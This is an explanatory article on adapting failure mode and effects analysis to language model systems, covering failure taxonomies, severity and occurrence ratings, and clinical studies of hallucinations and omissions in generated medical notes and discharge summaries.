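# Failure mode and effects analysis for language model systems: building the failure taxonomy and rating severity and occurrence

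## How failure mode and effects analysis works, and where language models strain it

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a product might fail, what would follow from each failure, and which failures deserve attention first. It is best done before the product goes into use. A team lists each way the product could fail on a worksheet and scores it for how bad, how frequent and how hard to catch the failure is. Engineers use the method on cars, aircraft and electronics, and hospitals use it on procedures such as radiotherapy.

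More recently, some teams have begun to apply FMEA to language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They usually analyse the whole language model system, which includes the model, its prompts (the instructions it receives), the documents it retrieves, its tools and memory, any checks on its output, and the people who use it. FMEA was developed around parts that break, but a language model system can give a bad answer even when every part is working. Whether FMEA works for these systems depends largely on one column of the worksheet, the list of failure modes.

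### The worksheet, line by line

The pressure relief valve on a domestic hot-water tank, for example, is a disc that a spring presses against a seat. The analysis starts with the valve's two functions, which are to open when the pressure in the tank passes a set limit and to stay shut below that limit.

The team next lists the failure modes. A failure mode is the observable way in which an item falls short of a function. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines it as "the manner by which a failure is observed". For example, the valve might fail to open, or it might drip when closed. A cause is whatever produces the mode, such as limescale that cements the disc to its seat. An effect is what follows from the mode, and the Department of Defense distinguished three levels of it. If the valve stays shut, these are: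 no water passes the valve (the local effect), pressure rises in the tank (the effect one level up), and the tank bursts (the end effect). Finally, the team records the controls, which are anything that prevents the failure or catches it before it does harm.

People new to the method tend to confuse modes, causes and effects, which matters a good deal for language models. Readers of the mode column wouldn't know what to look for from the outside if it listed "limescale", which is a cause, or which part to redesign if it listed "burst tank", which is an effect.

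| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open above the limit | Stays shut | Limescale on the seat | An overheating tank can burst | Owner pulls the test lever once a year | 10 | 3 | 6 | 180 |
| Open above the limit | Stays shut | Factory fits too stiff a spring | An overheating tank can burst | Factory tests every valve under pressure | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
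| Stay shut below the limit | Drips | Grit on the seat | Wasted water, damp floor | Owner sees the drip | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

The last four columns hold the ratings, which are illustrative here. Severity (S) rates how bad the effect is, occurrence (O) how often the failure mode arises, and detection (D) how likely the failure is to slip past the controls, each from 1 to 10. The D scale runs against intuition, since a 10 means that the controls will almost certainly miss the failure. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

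$$RPN = S \times O \times D$$

It can run from 1 to 1,000, and the team works down the sheet from the highest value. The first two lines share a mode and an effect, so they share an S of 10. They differ in cause and therefore in O and D, because the factory tests every valve while many owners forget the lever. Suppose the maker now finds a coating to which limescale does not stick. The team rates the first line again, O falls from 3 to 1, and the RPN drops from 180 to 60. (The product also puts a possible burst at 40 beside a drip at 36, an oddity that comes up again with the worked analysis of an airline assistant.)

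The method comes from the US military, though sources disagree about when. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* dates it to the 1940s and to a written procedure from 1949, MIL-P-1629. Other accounts credit reliability engineers in the late 1950s. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) prefers 1949 and notes that the literature disagrees on both the year and the organisation. The Department of Defense revised its procedure in 1980 as MIL-STD-1629A, the document quoted above, and cancelled it in 1998 without a replacement. The method had spread to spaceflight, civil aviation and the car industry long before then.

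Two documents are current. IEC 60812, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard, now in its third edition. Its identical British text, BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), follows much the same steps as the valve example, except that the team notes existing controls, then effects, then causes. It defines FMECA, with a C for criticality, as an analysis that also ranks the modes, but uses "FMEA" for both. Car makers and their suppliers have their own handbook, which the American industry group AIAG (2019) wrote with its German counterpart, the VDA. The handbook sets out seven steps, from planning to documentation, and replaces the RPN with Action Priority, a table that gives each combination of S, O and D a high, medium or low priority.

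The 1980 version of the standard states that it "does not apply to software", but the 2018 version covers hardware, software, processes and human action, in any combination. A language model system whose output goes to a person is such a combination, so it falls within the current scope, but teams run into trouble when they try to fill in the worksheet.

### One line for everything the model gets wrong

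*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) includes an early worksheet for a workflow with an AI system. In this simplified nuclear medicine workflow, a model marks tumours or outlines organs on a PET/CT scan, and physicians then decide on treatment. The model analyses images and writes no text, but the analysis shows what happens when the list of failure modes is too short.

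They followed a method that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine had developed for radiotherapy. It starts with a map of the whole clinical process, continues with an FMEA of each step, and adds a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a harm to the combinations of events that could produce it. The first pass of the FMEA ignores any checks already in place, so that they do not bias the ratings. On the scales of this method an O of 1 stands for a failure in fewer than 0.01% of cases and an O of 10 for one in more than 5%, while S runs from no effect to catastrophe. (The percentages printed for D look garbled: no one would give the best rating to a check that catches 0.99% of errors.)

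For the model itself the sheet has a single failure mode, "faulty model prediction", with three causes.

| Cause of "faulty model prediction" | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-robust model | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

The 240 is the highest number in the analysis, and it is hard to use even though each step behind it is sensible. Mercolli and colleagues reason that someone who knows nothing about a model's robustness has to assume that it is unreliable. They kept O at 3 because they expected ordinary inputs and no deliberate attack. They set S at 8 because a wrong output could lead to a wrong treatment, and D at 10 because the error might well go unnoticed.

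The effect column lists "faulty AI output" for all three causes, which only restates the failure mode. An imaging model can make at least two kinds of error, and they differ in severity. It can miss a tumour, which may then go untreated, or mark healthy tissue, which may lead to a needless biopsy. They also differ in detection, because a physician can see a false mark on the screen and reject it, while the model displays nothing for a tumour it missed. Both errors nevertheless share a single severity score (S) of 8 and a single detection score (D) of 10. A hospital also can't test a control against "faulty prediction" in general. It has to choose whether to measure how many missed tumours a second reader finds or how many false marks.

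The vagueness also allows inconsistent ratings. "Faulty AI output" appears again further down the sheet as a cause of physicians misreading the data, with an O of 6, yet none of the three causes of a faulty prediction has an O above 3. Faulty outputs presumably cannot mislead physicians more often than they occur, so the most likely explanation is that the team had different errors in mind each time.

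Mercolli and colleagues wanted to show that a clinic can run an unreliable component safely if the steps around it catch its mistakes, as radiotherapy departments do with accelerators. They were not trying to catalogue a model's errors. They advise a clinic that cannot see inside a model to give it a high RPN and put its effort into the physicians' review, for instance by having a second person sign off the decision. This is reasonable advice when a specialist is reading the scan, but it is much less help to a team that wants to know what to change in the system or which of its answers a reviewer should check twice.

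The one-line approach is even worse for text, because text can be wrong in many more ways. A customer-service assistant can state a refund policy that does not exist, leave out a condition of the real one, quote last year's version, or state the policy correctly but miscalculate the refund. The customer loses something different in each case. Comparing the answer with the current policy document would probably catch the invented policy but miss the arithmetic error.

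### Torc's analysis of the training pipeline

The other early approach, *The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at the autonomous-vehicle developer Torc Robotics, treats machine learning as a production process and applies the kind of FMEA that car makers use on an assembly line. The process has eleven steps. In the first five, developers request, collect, ingest, validate and preprocess data. They then train, tune, analyse, deploy and validate the model, and finally analyse feedback from its use.

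Each step has its own potential failures, most of which have a known remedy. If data collection takes too long, the model may learn from the wrong season, so the data request should specify the season, place and time of day. If developers judge a model on a single metric, they may miss a weakness that another metric would reveal. A model that goes on learning after release may pick up something no one has validated, so the remedy is not to enable such learning. Schmitt and colleagues put all this into a template that teams can adapt, with the usual columns for S, O, D and RPN and guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to prompt the search for failures. The format has the advantage that safety assessors already know how to read it.

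The eleven steps leave out the model's output. The consequences listed for each step tend to stop at phrases like "biased or incorrect models", without describing what an incorrect model would do on the road. For a passenger, or anyone else affected, nearly everything in the pipeline is a cause. "Poor handling of missing values" explains why a model might fail, but a team can only rate severity meaningfully from a description of the failure itself, such as "does not register a pedestrian at dusk". Across the steps, Schmitt and colleagues found a pattern of data issues, model limitations and deployment limitations, which also sorts failures by where they come from.

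The pipeline view has a further limit for language models, because many organisations rent their model from another company. They did not collect the training data and cannot retrain the model on better data, so they do not control the first seven or eight steps. Schmitt and colleagues also leave a worked application to a later publication, so there is no evidence yet of how the ratings turn out in practice.

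The Bern sheet covers the output in a single line, while Torc's has dozens of lines but none for the output. Neither contains a failure taxonomy, an agreed list of failure modes with definitions and rules for assigning a given output to one of them. A longer list would help, but some assumptions behind the rest of the worksheet are also harder to justify for a language model system.

### Where the method strains

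A language model system may give different answers to the same question. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. Engineers are used to chance, since O is a frequency and valves from one batch scale up at different speeds. But a valve that opens at the right pressure in the morning will almost certainly do so again in the afternoon, so engineers can learn something lasting about it from a single test. If a language model system gets a certain question wrong one time in ten, it will pass a single test of that question nine times out of ten. Schmitt and colleagues observe that safety standards often assume deterministic behaviour, which conflicts with the probabilistic nature of machine learning. The models in their vehicles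 normally give the same result for the same image, so the concern there is mainly unfamiliar inputs. With a language model, familiar inputs also need repeated tests, and a later section covers the statistics of how many an O rating requires.

A different problem is that a language model system can fail without a broken part. Every line of the valve's sheet traces back to something physical, and the Department of Defense's definition of a failure cause also lists "physical or chemical processes" before defects of design and quality. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines a failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". A second entry, Electropedia's *failure* (2020), from a part of the vocabulary outside dependability, describes the ability as terminating and says the concept does not apply to items that consist only of software. An assistant that invents a refund policy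 has not lost any ability. It could have produced the same sentence on its first day, and the server, the model and the document store are all running as their makers intended. This is a behavioural failure, meaning a failure in what the system says or does although no component has broken.

The neighbouring term, *fault*, is easier to apply to language models. Electropedia's entry *fault* (2015) defines it as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state", and a note allows the fault to come from a deficiency in specification or design. The definitions can therefore stretch to cover a behavioural failure, but "as required" is hard to pin down. The Department of Defense expected contractors to settle in advance what counted as a failure, in terms of "performance parameters and allowable limits" for each output. For the valve, those are a pressure and a tolerance, which can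 be checked with a gauge. No gauge can check a paragraph of advice, so somebody has to write down that an answer fails if it states a policy absent from the documents, or if it omits a condition that changes the result. Two reviewers of the same answer then have to agree on whether that has happened. This is most of the work of building a taxonomy, and hardware engineers could largely skip it.

The 1980 standard defines severity as the worst potential consequence of a failure. A stuck valve does much the same to any tank, but the harm from an error in generated text depends on who acts on it. A wrong dose does no harm if a pharmacist strikes it out, and may kill a patient who follows it. If such errors were rated by their worst consequence, a large share of the mistakes in a medical text would score 9 or 10, and S would no longer separate one line from another. The Bern analysis already has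 a similar problem. All seven lines for the steps after the model, where physicians interpret the scan and treat the patient, end in "patient damage" and have an S of 10, so only O and D distinguish them. The non-robust model gets an 8, although its errors could reach the patient only through those same steps.

A team could rate the typical consequence instead, but then it needs to know who reads the text, how carefully, and what they do next. The local effect, a false sentence in an answer, depends only on the output, but S is supposed to measure the end effect, which depends on the reader. The same false sentence can deserve a higher rating in a tool for patients than in one for pharmacists, so the team has to name the user in the worksheet before rating anything.

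Occurrence has its own difficulty, in that there is nowhere to look it up. The Department of Defense's standard lists among its references a handbook for predicting the reliability of electronic equipment, and catalogues record how each type of part tends to fail. One from 1991 puts 55% of relay failures down to not tripping, 26% to tripping without reason and 19% to short circuits. With such figures an engineer can calculate the criticality of a failure mode:

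$$C_m = \beta \cdot \alpha \cdot \lambda_p \cdot t$$

Here λₚ is the part's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that occur in this mode, β is the probability that the mode causes the effect in question, and t is the operating time. For example, suppose a relay fails once in a million hours and operates for 1,000 hours. If 55% of its failures are failures to trip, and half of those cause the feared effect, the criticality of that mode is 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.000275, or a little under three in ten thousand.

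Hardly any of this carries over to language models. No catalogue gives a λₚ for a language model in a particular system. Calculating α requires an agreed list of failure modes, which is still missing, and β depends on the reader. Even t is doubtful, since these systems fail per question or per task rather than per hour of running. Mercolli and colleagues had the same problem with their imaging model. They concede that reliable data are often missing and that the ratings are subjective, and they allow a clinic that trusts the vendor to assign a low O to a model with a medical device certificate, so that O reflects confidence in the certificate rather than a count of failures. Their scale also gives a 10 to any failure rate above 5%, so an assistant that gets one answer in fifteen wrong would rate the same as one that gets every second answer wrong.

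A failure rate that a team has measured itself also soon goes out of date. The supplier may replace the model with a new version, or someone in the organisation may edit the prompt or add documents to the store, and any of these changes can make some failures rarer and others more common. Mercolli and colleagues recommend that clinics test a model periodically and independently of the vendor, on their own test set that includes corrupted and deliberately misleading inputs, much as radiotherapy departments regularly re-measure the dose their machines deliver. This practice also suits language model systems, and a change of version is an obvious time to repeat the test. Testing text takes more work, though. Testers can lay a tumour detector's marks over a radiologist's, but a generated answer may differ from a reference answer in every word and still be right, so they have to decide beforehand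 which differences count as failures and what to call each one.

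## Generated consultation notes: counting errors and grading their harm

Notes of medical consultations are convenient to test because testers can compare them with a transcript of what the doctor and the patient said. Several companies sell software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then checks and signs. One of them, TORTUS in London, had doctors compare such notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI), and reports what the doctors found in 450 notes.

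Their work has a list of failure modes with definitions, a rule for severity and a scale for occurrence, though they do not present it as an FMEA. They tried all of it on real outputs, which neither the Bern team nor Torc did. Work of this kind is rare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which had analysed the risks to patients.

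### The failure modes

In CREOLA, a hallucination is a sentence in the note that the transcript does not support, and an omission is a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript whose content is missing from the note. *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*, a September 2024 preprint by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, divides hallucinations into four types by what went wrong, and omissions into three by the part of the consultation that is missing. The examples below come from the preprint, with the reviewers' reasons.

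| Failure mode | What the note does | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | States something that nobody said | An urgent referral to the emergency department | Major |
| Negation | Denies a relevant fact | "No other significant symptoms", although the patient felt tired and hot | Major |
| Contextual | Mixes up separate topics | Lists a missed dose of epilepsy medicine under past history, although it bears on the present problem | Minor |
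| Causality | Supplies a cause that the doctor did not give | Chest pain, "possibly stress related" | Major |
| Omission: current issues | Leaves out part of the present complaint | The patient's heart has been racing since the morning | Major |
| Omission: background | Leaves out past illness, medicines, allergies, family or social history | The patient has no allergies | Major |
| Omission: information and plan | Leaves out explanations or next steps | Advice to call straight back if a pregnancy test is positive | Major |

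Reviewers grade an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and as minor otherwise. They grade each error separately, so two omissions of the same type can get different grades. In the preprint's examples, a missing smoking history is major for a patient with chest pain who smokes two packs a day, because smoking raises the risk of a heart attack, and minor for an asthmatic who doesn't smoke. An accurate statement can still count as a hallucination. One reviewer noted that an assessment was accurate but marked it as a minor fabrication because the doctor had never said it.

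These are failure modes in the sense of the valve worksheet, since a reader can observe each of them without knowing anything about the model, but the boundaries between them are less clear. The preprint lists one sentence, about a chronic cough and breathlessness "possibly exacerbated by smoking", under both fabrication and causality, with a different reason each time. The false "No other significant symptoms" contradicts the patient's tiredness and also leaves it out, so a reviewer would find a hallucination when working from the note but an omission when working from the transcript. The definitions don't include a rule for which label takes precedence. Anyone who wants a separate O rating for each type would have to add one, because reclassifying a handful of sentences would noticeably change the smaller counts.

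### Labelling and counts

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each. Most experiments tried a different prompt or sequence of steps for turning a transcript into a note. The transcripts came mostly from PriMock, a public collection of mock primary care consultations.

They recruited 50 doctors to review the notes, at £5 a note. The doctors first had to take a short course and answer a questionnaire on it correctly. Two of them then reviewed each note. They looked for evidence in the transcript for every sentence of the note, and checked whether the note left out anything clinically relevant from the transcript. To save searching, the software highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document. If the two reviewers disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience decided.

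| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors | Share that were major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 | 44% |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 | 16.7% |

Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, 56 negations, 33 contextual errors and 20 invented causes. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients. More than half of the major omissions concerned the present complaint.

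Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of a single error picked at random, since 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with only about one in six omissions. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A team deciding which to address first would therefore have good reason to choose omissions. Separate columns for S and O are meant to help with this kind of decision.

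The two rates also have different denominators. Many transcript sentences are greetings or fillers such as "Okay. Right." that no note should include, so the 3.45% omission rate understates how much of the relevant material the notes left out. Counted per note, the errors average about 0.4 hallucinated and 3.8 omitted sentences, a difference discussed in the section on occurrence ratings.

The 1.47%, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* lists as the lowest in a range of published hallucination rates that reaches 61.6%, is also an average over 18 set-ups, some of which the team tried once and dropped. A single bad experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The total of 450 notes also seems to include 25 that clinicians wrote by hand for comparison, since the experiments only add up to 450 with those included. This evidence doesn't show that any product has a hallucination rate of 1.47%. A team that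 wants an occurrence (O) rating for its own system needs the count for one configuration, so the counts for individual experiments are much more useful.

### From an error to a risk level

After the doctors sorted the errors into major and minor, the team graded the major ones by the harm they could do. It used five consequence classes, based on the injury and the number of patients who suffer it.

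| Possible harm | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without early recovery | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe injury with early recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
| Minor injury without early recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
| Minor injury with early recovery, minor upset or inconvenience | Minor | Significant |

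The words "major" and "minor" have two meanings here, so the names of the five consequence classes are capitalized. A major hallucination is one that could change the patient's care, and its consequence may fall in any of the five classes. Because a note concerns one patient, an isolated error is rated no higher than Major, even if it is fatal. Catastrophic would apply to an error that recurs across many patients' notes, such as regularly leaving out allergies.

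The grading also includes likelihood, which runs from "very low" to "very high". The verbal definitions are vague ("medium" means "possible"), so Asgari and colleagues add percentages based on how many of 25 notes contain the error. A matrix then combines likelihood and consequence into a risk level from 1 to 5.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
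| Very high (over 90%) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (60–90%) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (10–60%) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (1–10%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (under 1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The matrix combines severity (S) and occurrence (O) without detection (D), like the criticality ranking in an FMECA, so it leaves out the effect of the doctor reading the draft before signing it. This is consistent with the major/minor rule, under which errors are graded as if nobody corrects them, and with the first pass of the Bern analysis, which also left out existing checks. The matrix is a sensible way to compare two prompts, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on the doctor's review would also need to rate detection. A doctor will probably catch an invented referral more readily than a missing sentence, much as false marks on a scan are easier to catch than missed tumours, and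 a colleague who reads the note a month later cannot notice the omission at all.

The likelihood figures also count errors in notes, while the consequence classes describe injuries to patients, and most wrong notes do not injure anyone. The criticality formula for relays accounts for this with its factor β. CREOLA has no such factor, so its risk levels are too high, probably by a different amount for each type of error.

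Asgari and colleagues say that protocols for certifying medical devices inspired their grading scheme, and they cite ISO 13485 on quality management and ISO 14971 on risk management. They name no NHS standard, but their classes and scores from 1 to 5 resemble British practice under DCB0129, the clinical risk management standard for developers of health software. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, DCB0129 is legally required in England and obliges developers to carry out a risk assessment. The standard may soon change, since NHS England invited comments until 11 September 2026 on how to improve it (*Clinical Risk Management*).

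CREOLA sets no level at which a risk becomes acceptable, but NHS guidance suggests one. The *111 Referral Standard* from PRSB, a body that sets standards for health records, recommends that suppliers aim for a score of 2 or lower in their DCB0129 assessments. In the matrix above, an error with a Major consequence meets that target only if its likelihood is very low, which means it occurs in fewer than 1% of notes. The missing advice about the pregnancy test would be Major if the doctor was worried about an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill. If reviewers found one such omission in 25 notes, the rate would be 4%. That falls in the "low" class, which runs from 1% to just under 10%, so the score would be 3 and the single omission would be enough to miss the target.

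More notes would help, but the scale is also too coarse at the low end. With 25 notes, an error can rate "very low" only if nobody saw it, and such an error may still occur in several per cent of notes. The radiotherapy scale in the Bern analysis distinguishes rates down to 0.01%, while CREOLA's puts everything under 1% in one class. A fatal error in one note in 200 and one in 20,000 both get a 2 under CREOLA, although they are very different problems for a tool that drafts thousands of notes a day.

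### Changing the prompt

The counts were most useful for comparing one version of the system with another. The experiments below all used 25 notes.

| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 5 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: new template and style rules | 1 | 7 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: extract facts, then write | 25 | 29 | 47 | 188 |
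| 11: fixed fields for a record system | 2 | 1 | 0 | 54 |

The prompt in Experiment 3 told the model that every decision it made was "life or death" and forbade it to suggest causes. Experiment 8 dropped both instructions and instead required the note to include important negative findings, say whether the patient had drug allergies, and give the dose, frequency and reason for each medicine. The model also had to write "unknown" if the transcript did not give the status of a problem. Several of these rules cover omissions that the reviewers had labelled as major, such as the missing "no allergies". In a worksheet, the rules would go in the control column beside the omission failure mode.

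Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, which Asgari and colleagues report as a 75% reduction, but this is weak evidence of improvement. If both prompts were equally prone to such errors, five errors would still split 4 to 1 or more unevenly three times in eight. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is more convincing, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in forty. Both calculations treat the errors as independent, though errors in the same note may well not be. It is also unclear which change helped, because the team rewrote most of the template and the style rules between these two experiments, despite aiming to alter one thing at a time.

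In Experiment 5, the most instructive, the model first broke the transcript into a list of short facts, a step the team called atomisation, and then wrote the note from the list. Major hallucinations rose from 4 in Experiment 3 to 25, and major omissions roughly doubled, although many engineers would expect this design to make the notes more accurate. A rise of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Asgari and colleagues do not explain the result. One possibility is that a bare list loses the context of each fact, such as which symptom came first, and that the model then guesses when it recombines the facts. The team rejected the design on the counts alone because they considered the increase too large for a safety grading to be worthwhile.

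Experiment 11 was the last of four attempts to produce notes in the fixed fields that an electronic record requires. The first attempt, Experiment 6, had 61 major omissions, and Experiment 11 had none. Compared with Experiment 8, Experiment 11 had one more major hallucination and ten fewer major omissions. It is clearly better by count, with 2 major errors against 11. We would need the consequence classes to tell whether it is still better once the errors are weighted by harm, because two invented treatment plans could be worse than ten missing details.

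### How far the results carry over

All the generated notes came from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The team set the temperature to 0, so that the model nearly always chose the most probable next piece of text, and fixed the seed that controls any remaining randomness. These settings make it easier to attribute a difference to the prompt, but they also remove most of the variation that makes a single test of a language model so uninformative. Each prompt produced one note per transcript, so the counts do not show how often a second attempt at the same consultation would have gone wrong in a different way.

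The team improved its prompts by studying the errors on the 25 transcripts, then measured the improvement on the same transcripts, because each experiment had to use the same inputs as its baseline. Rules written to fix particular omissions may therefore work less well on consultations the team has never seen. Experiment 18 partly addressed this by moving to a second public dataset, ACI-Bench, but the results for Experiments 8 and 11 come from the original set. The model also received finished transcripts of staged conversations, whereas a product in a busy surgery has to handle accents, interruptions and misheard drug names.

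Asgari and colleagues describe their best results as better than human, comparing them with an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. Experiments 8 and 11 had fewer of both, even with minor errors included, but the two studies used different reviewers and counting rules. The team's own comparison, in Experiment 17, was less favorable to the model, as clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

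Everyone who wrote the article worked for TORTUS, and the baseline prompts came from the company's product. Two of the writers, Elham Asgari and Dominic Pimenta, reviewed all the doctors' labels and scored the harm. These ties don't make the counts wrong, and the publication of Experiment 5 suggests that the company had nothing to hide. But the severity ratings depend on the judgement of two people with a stake in the outcome, and TORTUS reports that nine NHS sites already use the method.

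An independent team could repeat the ratings because the transcripts and prompts are public. However, the article doesn't report how often the two reviewers of a note agreed before the senior clinician stepped in, so it is hard to tell whether "major" meant the same thing to each of the 50 doctors. Researchers in Geneva have since investigated this question using discharge summaries.

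## Generated discharge summaries: can reviewers agree on modes and ratings?

When a patient leaves hospital, the next doctor relies on the discharge summary to learn what happened there, which medicines the patient should take and what needs following up. The summary condenses a whole hospital record, so a language model has more opportunities to lose or distort a fact than when it summarises one consultation. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, developed an FMECA for such summaries at the Geneva University Hospitals and tested whether reviewers working separately gave the same ratings.

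### The Geneva analysis

A panel of eight experts from several disciplines compiled the failure modes from the literature and brainstorming. The final taxonomy has 14 modes, sorted into categories. The team kept the three standard ratings but cut each scale to five points, so the maximum S × O × D is 125 instead of 1,000.

A short scale is easier to define in words. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a Sri Lankan teaching hospital used one published by ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation. A severity of 1 means that nobody notices the failure, 2 that it causes some trouble but no injury, and 3 that the patient may need more care, such as a longer stay. Reviewers can settle a disagreement about these levels by thinking of an actual patient, but they would struggle to explain why an omission deserves a 7 rather than a 6 on a 10-point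 scale.

The Geneva reviewers independently annotated 36 summaries in two rounds. The open model GPT-OSS 120B had written the summaries from the real records of four patients. FMEA teams often decide their scores together instead, and *Risk Management in Magnetic Resonance*, a conventional hospital FMECA, required unanimous consensus. A unanimous score looks the same on the worksheet whether everyone agreed from the start or one senior person persuaded the others.

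Agreement rose between the rounds and ended up moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present, and good on severity and detectability. Bednarczyk and colleagues did not compare ratings of occurrence, which is sensible because a reviewer can't tell from one summary how often a failure happens. A team can count occurrences afterwards if the reviewers have labelled the failures consistently. The reviewers also found the framework easy to use, giving it a mean score of 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted version of the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire.

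The reason agreement rose is less clear. Practice probably helped, and clearer instructions may have too. But the 36 summaries covered only four patients, an average of nine each, so the reviewers may also have come to know those records unusually well. A stricter test would use new reviewers and new patients.

Hardly anyone had tried anything similar. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, found that only six of 30 studies had analysed failures and only one (3%) had analysed risks to patients, the figure cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. A follow-up, *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026), covered 32 studies from June 2024 to September 2025. Half of them analysed failures, but again only one analysed patient risk. That study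 used risk matrices, so it was probably CREOLA.

The one study in the first review, *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen et al., 2023), includes a safety analysis of 71 cases in which physicians had preferred either the model's summary or a medical expert's. The researchers asked how much harm could follow if a clinic used the worse summary, and how likely that harm was. The first question is about severity, and the second is close to β in the criticality formula, the probability that a given failure leads to the feared effect. But both questions apply to a whole summary, so the answers don't distinguish a missing allergy from an invented diagnosis.

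### What kappa measures

Two reviewers who mark errors at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks an error. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

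Suppose two reviewers check 100 summaries for two failure modes. Half seem to leave out a follow-up appointment, and very few list a made-up allergy.

| Failure mode | Both mark it | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing appointment | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Invented allergy | 1 | 4 | 4 | 91 | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |

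The reviewers disagree on eight summaries for each mode, but κ is 0.84 for the common mode and 0.16 for the rare one, the invented allergy. Each reviewer marks an invented allergy in 5 of 100 summaries, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. The low κ does reflect a real problem that is not apparent from the 92% agreement, because the reviewers agree on only one of the nine summaries that either of them marked.

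But κ is a poor guide to why they disagreed. If two reviewers, working independently, each catch 90% of real errors and wrongly mark 5% of sound summaries, their κ will be about 0.72 when half of the summaries contain the error, but about 0.23 when one in 50 does. A team that saw only the second figure might rewrite a definition that was already good. κ is also unstable. In the table, if the second reviewer had marked one more of the allergies that the first reviewer marked, and one fewer of those that the first did not, κ would have risen from 0.16 to 0.37.

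This is a problem for FMEA because the most severe failures are often rare. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), a study of generated chest X-ray reports, two radiologists agreed on 79% of error grades for abnormal findings, but κ was low because most cases had no error. For the overall risk category of a report, κ was 0.303 unweighted and 0.446 weighted. Weighted κ gives partial credit for near misses, so it suits ordered ratings such as severity, where 3 versus 4 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

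One remedy is to ask a broader question, such as whether a summary contains *any* error. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a project that summarises mental health records, compared a model's judgement on this question with a human annotator's. About a third of the summaries counted as positive, and κ then no longer diverged from Gwet's AC1, a measure that rare categories distort less. However, the resulting figure does not measure agreement on individual failure modes. For those, a team does better to publish the four counts, as in the table above, and to add summaries with planted examples of the rare modes when it tests its definitions.

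### Thirty-one clinicians in Flanders

The Ghent study has far more raters than the Geneva study. Deschepper (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, asked 31 clinicians to assess the same 30 summaries of Dutch discharge letters. Doctors had altered the letters to hide the patients' identities. For each summary, the clinicians answered 61 questions about layout and 33 about content. When they judged content wrong, they had to say whether information was missing, irrelevant or hallucinated. They did not rate severity or detection, so the study is relevant only to the labelling of failures.

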